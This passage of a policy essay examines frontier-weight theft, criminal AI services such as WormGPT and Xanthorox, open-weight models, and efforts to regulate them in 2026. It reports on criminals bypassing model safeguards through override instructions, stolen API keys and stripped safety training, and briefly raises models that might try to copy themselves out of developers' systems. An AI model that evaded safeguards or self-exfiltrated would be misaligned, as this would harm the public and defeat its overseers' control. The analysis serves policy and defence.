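Several security failures in 2026 involved companies with closed frontier models. No public evidence shows that weights were among the losses.

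On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

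Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial begins on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. A defence motion said prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

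The recorder could have captured methods and plans, though not a frontier model's weights. Executives and researchers discussed proprietary research and products in the room where it was planted, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The circuit board inside retails for $13.99, which shows how little equipment it can take to go after a company's ideas.

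In October, the security start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). The agents got in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages (Crónica Viva, *EEUU*, 2026).

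Anthropic said the exposed information concerned only computer systems, sales and human resources, and that its weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and blocked the access that day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Both companies have an interest in how serious the breach looks. Even on Anthropic's account, outsiders got into internal messages and meeting records, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a company's methods to leak through sources like these.

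People also gained access to Mythos without permission, but sending requests to a hosted model does not give an intruder its weights.

No frontier developer had publicly confirmed the theft of its closed weights by early December 2026. This is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by intelligence services. A gang that stole a leading model would probably want to make money from it, and customers or victims might recognise the model's abilities. An intelligence service could use a copy secretly for years. RAND's national security interviewees said the public never hears about the vast majority of top state operations they know of. Ladish makes a similar point from leaked US National Security Agency records, in which most of the targets had never appeared in public reports.

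The evidence about Chinese companies is slightly better. In September, American security agencies accused six of them of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that had the weights could produce as many answers as it liked on its own chips, with the full reasoning included, so it would have little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts. The campaigns therefore suggest that these companies did not have the weights of the models they were copying, though a Chinese intelligence service might have weights that it does not share.

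### How long a stolen copy stays valuable

A thief gets the model without its safeguards or its developer's monitoring. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, and a thief could do the same to a stolen frontier model. The thief can also use a model that the developer has not released. But the copy stays as it was when stolen, while the developer keeps working on the next model.

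Open-weight models catch up with the copy as well. After that, anyone can download something equally good, and the theft no longer gives the thief an advantage. If open-weight models match a closed model L months after its release, and the thief takes the weights s months after release, the advantage lasts:

L − s months

If the theft comes before release, s is negative and the advantage lasts longer. SemiAnalysis estimated that Fable 5 was released 114 days, or 3.7 months, after its training ended. The table uses lags of four and seven months, the ends of the range AISI found for hacking.

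| Time of theft | Advantage if L is 4 months | Advantage if L is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, 3.7 months before release | 7.7 months | 10.7 months |
| Day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| Two months after release | 2 months | 5 months |
| Six months after release | None | 1 month |

A single theft therefore gives the thief an advantage of months, some of which is lost setting up servers to run the model. It never puts the thief ahead of the owner. The more a criminal group planned to do with the model, the more hardware it would need.

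A few months of early access can still be enough for serious harm. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone gets that early access, and defenders lose the same amount of time to prepare. If someone had leaked Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have had it while Project Glasswing's defenders were just starting to look for flaws, about five months before GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar skills.

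The table assumes that other developers keep publishing strong models. If a law stopped them, a stolen copy would keep its advantage much longer. Limits on release also make theft more attractive. In the earlier example of a year-long ban on releases, someone who stole a leader's private model would gain almost nine months' advantage. A law that strictly limits publication therefore also needs strict rules on security.

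### Thieves who can do more

A group that repeatedly stole new models could stay ahead of open-weight models for longer than one that stole a single model. Suppose open-weight models lag the latest models by L months, and the group steals the latest model on its release day every T months. When T is longer than L, the group is ahead of open-weight models for a fraction L ÷ T of the time. With a four-month lag, one theft a year would keep it ahead for a third of the time, and a theft every four months would keep it ahead all the time. Its best model would still be no newer than the owner's.

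Few groups could steal weights repeatedly, because each break-in risks discovery, after which the developer can close the gap the thieves used. Ladish notes that state hackers must choose their targets carefully because previously unknown software flaws are expensive to find and may become useless once somebody notices an attack. But RAND points out that states can reuse their tools and networks, which makes each extra operation much cheaper, and that their intrusions usually go undetected for years. A spy inside the company could have a similar advantage. Repeated theft is therefore a realistic concern with states, but much less so with gangs.

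A state may also have the chips to train a stolen model further. In the earlier model of the gap between leaders and followers, a theft cuts the gap to zero. It then grows back, and after t months it is:

(1 − a) ÷ k × (1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>)

With the middle values used earlier for the follower's own pace (a = 0.5) and the rate at which it benefits from copying (k = 0.125), the gap grows back to 2.1 months of progress half a year after the theft and 3.1 months after a year, compared with four months originally. A single theft therefore gives even a capable follower only a temporary boost, as long as the leaders keep advancing.

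The result is very different if a law has stopped the leaders. Without a theft, the same follower would be 3.2 months ahead of the old frontier a year after the halt. If it stole the best model on the day of the halt, it would be six months ahead, because it would lose no time catching up. This assumes that the follower can keep improving the model at its usual pace without the original training data and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the methods behind a model can be learned from its weights, but not all. For a criminal group, *a* is close to zero, so theft would bring it level with the halted leaders but not ahead of them.

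Thiergart is most worried about models that can do much of AI research themselves. If stolen, such a model could help build its own successor, which would remove the main reason a stolen copy loses value. She expects progress to speed up sharply at that stage, giving rival states more reason to sabotage each other's projects. Stolen information about how a developer works would help them do so. She also wants developers to treat such models as possible insider threats that might try to copy themselves outside the developer's systems.

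An automated researcher needs chips, both to run and to test its ideas. A thief with a tenth of the owner's computing power could run about a tenth as many copies. If research speed rose in proportion to the number of copies, the thief would advance at a tenth of the owner's pace. If speed rose only with the square root of that number, because extra copies were less useful, the thief would advance at about a third of the owner's pace. The owner stays ahead in both cases unless it has to stop or a saboteur stops it. If that happened, a state with large data centres could take the lead with a stolen model. A gang with a few servers could ask the same model for research ideas but could not test most of them.

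## What criminals use now

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots with names like WormGPT and FraudGPT, which they say will help with fraud or hacking and never refuse. If criminals were building models to rival the lawful ones, those models would most likely appear in these products. Investigators who have examined the products have nearly always found that they run on a model someone else built.

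### The products and the models beneath them

The original WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 for €60 to €100 a month, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025). It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Kimi K3 has more than 400 times as many parameters. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that criminals had turned to GPT-J because ChatGPT's safeguards were improving. WormGPT's maker claimed to have fine-tuned the model on data about malicious software, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The service closed in August 2023, on the day the journalist Brian Krebs revealed who ran it.

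Other sellers soon took over the name. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, got access to two later versions, both advertised on BreachForums. The October 2024 version had about 7,500 members in its Telegram channel. Its hidden instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and technical details in its answers matched Mixtral's design. The February 2025 version was a wrapper around xAI's Grok.

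WormGPT 4, from September 2025, is the closest to an exception, because its sellers won't say whether they trained a model or found a way around someone else's safeguards. They charge $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access with the full source code, which would be a very low price for a model that cost millions of dollars to train. KawaiiGPT, a free rival from July 2025, relies on commercial models such as DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, though its maker says it is a custom-built model.

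The maker of Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, claimed to have built custom models and to run them on dedicated servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the service for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote usable malicious code, but it couldn't search the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws. Much of its hidden instructions was meant to override safeguards, which would be odd in a custom model. When asked what it was, the chatbot repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. That alone is weak evidence, but Google then investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. Scientific American adds that the maker had told followers on Telegram about using versions of Claude and DeepSeek.

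Xanthorox's terms even forbade customers from making phishing sites, which imitate real websites to collect passwords. Sancho and colleagues explain that anyone reselling a large company's model has to be careful about what customers do with it, because the company may notice.

Wider surveys of the market agree with these cases. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) traced 212 criminal services from 2023 back to eight underlying models. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market of wrappers, altered open-weight models and stolen accounts. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that essentially nobody in the criminal underground has the resources or knowledge to develop a frontier model. Neither these studies nor the threat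 reports that Google and Anthropic published up to September 2026 identify a criminal group that has trained a frontier model.

That is unsurprising given the sums involved. Scientific American counted at least 13 subscriptions to Xanthorox in its first months on open sale. At $300 a month each, they would bring in $3,900 a month, enough to rent an H100 chip for about 1,950 hours at $2 an hour. Training a model like DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, including the V3 model it was built on, takes roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about 120 years to save up for at that rate. One website trading on the WormGPT name claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors for a new model. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt the figure, and even if it is true, it would pay for only about half of those chip-hours.

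Some sellers have no product. When researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, tried to buy FraudGPT, the seller gave them a password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for software that would get them past the login page. Several other would-be buyers had lost money in the same way. The security company Rapid7 nevertheless calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy, which is a good reason to be careful with such companies' descriptions of this market.

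### Hosted models or open weights

Most evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that criminals prefer hosted commercial models, even though running an open-weight model themselves would leave no provider to spot them or cut them off.

Hughes and colleagues, academics with no security product to sell, searched a University of Cambridge archive of criminal forums for AI-related words. They collected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added threads up to July 2026. Forum members were fascinated by products like WormGPT and kept asking for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anybody had used one successfully. Members who did find AI useful mostly used ChatGPT or a similar service for help with ordinary programming. In early 2026 many of them took up Claude, as lawful programmers did.

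Safeguards had some effect on these choices. After late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Members then turned to discussing open models run offline, where a trick keeps working because nobody can update the safeguards. But those models were slower and less useful, and needed a lot of computing power.

This study comes close to the before-and-after comparison needed to test the argument about displaced users. When lawful services tightened their safeguards, some offenders looked to open-weight models. The rush to Claude about a year later suggests that the move was only partial and that many offenders cared more about quality. However, the study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses private groups, some of which are probably more skilled.

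Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that state-backed and criminal hackers keep using commercial models. It describes software that pools accounts with several providers or opens new ones automatically. In September, Anthropic reported that several criminal groups now break into companies mainly to get access to AI, especially API keys. These are codes that let a program use a customer's account, so a thief who has one can use the model for free, and the activity appears to be the customer's.

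One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A separate group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. Demand for Claude is strong enough that another group sold fake access to it. That group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

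Criminals would hardly go to this trouble if free open-weight models served them just as well, although a stolen key also saves them finding hardware. But Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, so anyone who had switched to open weights would be missing from its report. Google's information is also limited. It discovered that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, but it could say only that the model was probably not Gemini.

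The forum study and the company reports give very different impressions of how much AI helps criminals. Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly expanded existing businesses in spam, fake accounts and romance scams and did little for beginners, and they advise policymakers not to panic. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group that took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Both accounts can be right, since Anthropic chose its most notable cases and Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary forum members. The criminals in Anthropic's cases used a lawful company's models and did not need models built by criminals.

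Counts of forum posts are limited evidence of what criminals use. According to Transmit Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that posts on criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 6.5 times as often as any other model. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reports that over 77% of 7,400 underground posts about AI concerned bypassing the restrictions on public models. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts more than 22 million posts about AI and crime in the first half of 2026.

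None of these numbers measures use, because a post may be an advertisement, a complaint or a link to a news story. When Hughes and colleagues used a program to sort their threads, it put 97.3% under "other" and the remaining 2.7% under coding or hacking with AI. The companies that publish the counts also sell protection against the threats they count. Sophos, another such company, acknowledges that it did not check whether the "AI-led" criminal tools it found advertised in 2026 do what their sellers claim.

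Some observers think criminals are moving towards open-weight models. The security company ReliaQuest sees a growing preference on criminal forums for altered versions of models such as Qwen and Mistral. It says many users accept weaker performance in return for privacy and reliability. A Lawfare article describes an attacker who gave vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let the models work out the details. It argues that the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, running locally.

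ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored". The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test of how readily models would assist terrorists, in which altered open-weight models had almost no safeguards. But hobbyists and researchers also download these models. Of the four sources, only ReliaQuest describes what offenders as a group prefer.

Malicious software that consults a model while it runs can use a hosted model or an open one, and both have drawbacks. The provider of a hosted model can disable the program by cancelling its API key. A ransomware prototype from New York University avoids this by downloading an open model, but every infection then involves an 11-gigabyte download, which defenders are likely to notice. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that either method will become common soon. Google has since described an Android program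 called PROMPTSPY whose operators can replace its Gemini keys remotely, which makes cancelling a key less effective.

Hosted models were probably still most offenders' first choice in mid-2026, with open-weight models a growing second. That could change quickly. The forum data end on 10 July, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so forum users' low opinion of open models may already be out of date. The two categories also overlap, because criminals can use an open-weight model through someone else's service, as KawaiiGPT apparently did with DeepSeek and Kimi K2.

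### Sexual images and intimate deepfakes

The claim that unlicensed models are taking over is strongest for illegal sexual imagery. Most mainstream image services refuse to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes or to generate images of child sexual abuse, but neither task requires a frontier model. Freely available models run on home computers, and nobody can withdraw them.

Ciancaglini and Sancho report that apps for making fake nudes are now free or very cheap and need only a standard social media photo. Criminals can therefore blackmail people who have never taken an intimate picture, and teenagers who are active on social media are especially at risk. The same technology has led to a significant increase in computer-generated child abuse material, so police looking for children to rescue now have to separate real victims from invented ones. Hughes and colleagues cite an Anglia Ruskin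 University study that found that people in online abuse communities retrain models for their own purposes, partly to get around restrictions.

None of this work counts images by the model that produced them, so the claim that open models dominate is an inference from what those models can do and what the mainstream services refuse to do.

A mainstream service that stops blocking harmful requests can quickly become the main problem. xAI's Grok image generator, built into the social network X, had very few restrictions on sexual content. In early 2026 people used it to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues point out that Grok let any untrained user do this at scale, whereas specialist tools take effort and skill. While Grok allowed this, its users had little need for an unlicensed model.

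Where services do refuse to make fake nudes, some people sell them. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for one image or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues take these paid services as a sign that safeguards had made the images harder for ordinary people to produce, and suggest tracking prices to gauge how well safeguards work.

A rule can do some good even if it leaves unlicensed models with the whole market. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people make 1 million abusive images a year with lawful services and 100,000 with unlicensed models. If the lawful services start refusing these requests and some of their users switch, unlicensed output might triple to 300,000. The total would fall by 73%, but the rule would look like a failure to anyone who considered only the unlicensed share, which would rise from 9% to 100%.

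Deepfakes used for fraud may follow the same pattern, but the evidence is thinner. Rapid7 describes sellers who offer face swaps, cloned voices and forged selfies to get past identity checks at banks and other online services. Scientific American reports that an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Neither identifies the models the criminals used, and Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of deepfakes in commercial fraud was largely speculative.

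Unlicensed models take over when a task needs only modest ability and lawful services reliably refuse to do it. Scam messages also need little ability, but they can look like ordinary business letters, so lawful chatbots will often write them and criminals have little reason to go elsewhere. Difficult hacking has needed a stronger model, which helps to explain why gangs steal access to Claude. But open-weight models can handle more tasks as they improve, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the British hacking tests suggest. If closed services also get better at turning criminals away, criminals could switch to unlicensed models for hacking, as they have for sexual imagery.

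## Whether the law can reach weights that are already public

Criminals can turn to open-weight models only while somebody supplies them, and a government can intervene at several steps. It can restrict the training of a model, the publication of its weights, the companies that host it, the businesses that build on it, or the people who run it in private. At every step but the last, the people involved mostly work for identifiable companies with assets to lose, yet opponents of licensing often argue as if only the last step mattered.

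### Training

A rule on chips can affect a foreign developer that would ignore a direct order, because the rule binds the companies that sell or rent the hardware. In November 2026, the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to rent such chips abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

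The chip rule depends on who uses the chips, and it applies to open and closed models alike. But because the strongest open weights come from China, the rule may slow future open releases more than any measure aimed at openness. Dario Amodei made this argument in a July statement of Anthropic's position on open weights, writing that chip controls also hamper "the training of models that are out of reach of US law". Smuggling weakens these controls, and they don't affect models that have already been trained.

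### Publication

A company that publishes weights usually announces the release because it wants customers, investors or prestige. Its government can therefore identify it and forbid the next release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that Beijing could stop any Chinese developer from publishing, by law or by other means. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them unacceptably risky.

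Beijing has reasons to allow such releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious AI-assisted cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to change it. In his July speech on AI, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for "security and controllability", and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

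Two months later, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so the ministry isn't trying to recall weights that have already been released. Exporters of open-source technology would get a simplified licensing procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

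Officials can refuse even a simplified licence, so if the final rules keep this design, Beijing will have a formal way to stop a particular model before it is published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, 19 days after the draft appeared, and Beijing did not stop it.

The European Union regulates publication more directly. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but lose that exemption if their model poses a "systemic risk". They must then test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate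 models trained with less. A separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, falls below the systemic-risk line. For Kimi K3, a common rule of thumb gives a rough answer. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the line after:

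10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

DeepSeek trained its much smaller V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 is probably close to the threshold or over it. The open-source exemption also does not cover every model with public weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, notes that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with such a condition does not count as open.

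The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not remove copies of published weights that other people already have. A fine may also do little to deter a start-up in Beijing with no offices or assets in Europe, unless it wants European customers. The Act is therefore most useful before a release, when a developer can still add safeguards or decide not to publish.

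### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. A licensing law would be especially vulnerable, because courts are most suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they speak.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks that weights mostly fall outside First Amendment protection, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare instead describes language models as models of expressive activity, with "a clear claim" to be treated as pure speech, although it notes that the point is contestable. If courts accepted the claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, requiring the government to show that its law was narrowly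 drawn to serve a compelling interest.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could restrict the transmission of weights because of the dangerous abilities they provide, regardless of anything they might express. According to the article, courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even for source code.

One of the best-known cases involved DeCSS, a short program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting the program or linking to it. The court accepted that code is speech but held that the order targeted what the program did. The film studios won, but people kept sharing DeCSS. A similar victory over a publisher of weights would help the government more, because a developer that obeyed would also stop publishing newer models, while DVD pirates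 needed only the one program.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the law unsettled but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court described one form of these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court to justify a refusal. A law with similar requirements would resemble the transparent process that Anthropic asked for in June. It might also force officials to decide before they had finished testing a model, so it would work better if testing began well before the planned release.

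### Hosting

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through companies that run the models for them. Those who do download a model generally go to a large site such as Hugging Face. MacCarthy argues that an American ban could reach these sites and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so criminals would not necessarily find it easy to get a banned model. He points out that governments outlaw many things that some people still obtain, including child sexual abuse images. A ban would at least push dangerous models into the same kind of illegal markets as stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies and users would want to avoid.

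But criminals can bypass the big platforms. The leaked NovelAI and LLaMA weights spread as torrents, and a foreign website can host a file that Hugging Face has removed. MacCarthy acknowledged that the real gap is offshore companies and customers, and hoped to close it by cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks. He wanted the United States to begin that cooperation with safety talks planned for September.

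A ban on hosting would work better against services that offer a model by name, since they know which model they are running, than against companies that rent out bare servers. A server company may not know what its customers are running, and would find a renamed and fine-tuned copy hard to recognise even if it looked. Still, some criminal products, apparently including KawaiiGPT, depend on open models that other companies host. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, agrees that companies providing access are often best placed to act.

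### Commercial use

Businesses are easier still to regulate, because they have customers, auditors and contracts. Many American businesses already use Chinese open weights. Airbnb runs a customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Airbnb says its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many models, were Chinese.

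Chinese models would lose much of this business under a ban, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Inspectors can find a radio on a phone mast, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

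Keeping American businesses away from Chinese models would hardly inconvenience criminals. As Amodei put it, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." At most, it might affect them indirectly. Webster's account suggests that foreign customers and attention make publication worthwhile for Chinese developers. If so, losing the American market would remove one reason to publish the next model. It could also encourage publication, if developers kept giving models away to win users elsewhere.

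### Private copies

Once someone has a copy of the weights at home or on a rented server abroad, a government has few ways to find out. The European AI Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

A government could make possession of the weights a crime. In February 2025, the British government announced plans for a similar offence, possessing AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. A tool with one illegal purpose is a much easier target than a general-purpose model with millions of lawful users. Police find known abuse images partly by comparing digital fingerprints, but this would work less well for models because any fine-tuning changes a model's file and therefore its ordinary fingerprint. Prosecutors would mostly discover illegal copies while investigating other crimes.

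The offence could still deter hobbyists who now strip safeguards from models in public, and it would give prosecutors another charge against a fraudster or hacker they had already caught. But a determined criminal who is already willing to break into banks, for example, would probably ignore a rule on downloads too. The House committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

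The claim that rules constrain only people who choose to obey them is therefore nearly true of private copies. It is much less true of training, publication, hosting and commercial use, which a state can regulate to reduce criminals' future access to models, even if it cannot remove the copies they already have.

### The American dispute of 2026

Most of the American dispute in 2026 was about commercial use, where a ban would be relatively enforceable but would do little about crime. Officials had been considering restrictions since at least 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods or technology. It also drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models. Security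 officials discussed a public warning, and the White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who wanted to protect innovation blocked all four ideas.

Kimi K3's launch in July revived them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, these companies or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open-source models.

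On 24 July, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories, soon had 77 by PPC Land's count, including Google and OpenAI, and had more than 230 by September, according to Lawfare. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to expand access to compute and avoid "premature restrictions". Nvidia has a commercial interest, since wider use of open models could increase its chip sales, as Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune.

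Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, it published a statement in which Amodei said the company had "never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

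His critics were not persuaded. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it odd that an industry sued for training on pirated books would object when others took its outputs. It also said that worrying about capability only in the wrong state's hands "is not a safety argument." The Next Web recalled that when Anthropic's own models were withdrawn in June, the company objected, arguing that similar capabilities were widely available. By that reasoning, restricting a model takes it away only from people who follow the rules.

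The first two criticisms are mainly about Anthropic's consistency and motives. The Next Web's is about whether a restriction would work, and it is a stronger objection to a ban on one product than to a test that applies to everyone. But it still applies to Amodei's proposal, because a mandatory test achieves little unless the government can stop a model that fails, and a foreign developer may publish the model anyway. MacCarthy wants the government's risk review to cover open weights, and accepts that the government would need the power to ban models that fail. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise suggests making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests.

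MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. He says people can strip safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. The comparison is only partly fair, because the developer of a closed model can cancel the customer's account. A better answer is to test the open model after removing its safeguards, since that is the version a criminal would use.

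### What the United States had adopted by December

None of the proposed bans had become policy by early December. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework relies on developers who want the government's goodwill. One lobbyist told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

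Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese companies could face sanctions for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reported that the government had not put any of them on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, and described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. On 20 November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

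Adding more companies to the Entity List might have achieved less than either side expected. Axios wrote that listing them would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence, but Zhipu is already on the list and its weights are still public. The list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a company, and someone who downloads a public file supplies nothing. Hugging Face, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its own systems. Chips are a chokepoint but published files are not, so this experience fits Khawam's view that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

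A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House committees' report in November recommended building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, arguing that they lower costs across industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Of the measures in force, the November rule on remote access to chips is the most likely to affect what criminals can download in future.

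### A handful of suppliers

Criminals who use open weights depend on the few companies that can afford to train models near the frontier and are willing to publish the weights. In 2026 these were mostly Chinese, above all Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Any of them could stop publishing. The House committees say that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money with state support, and that their licence terms are getting stricter as more businesses adopt their models. American companies also change their policies. Meta, which built its reputation in AI on open models, kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed and then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2.

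One willing publisher is enough to keep up the supply. Suppose there were five, and each had a 70% chance of stopping within a year. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would stop is:

0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17%

These figures are invented. The Chinese companies are also not independent, because a single order from Beijing could stop all of them at once, so the supply is more fragile than the number of companies suggests.

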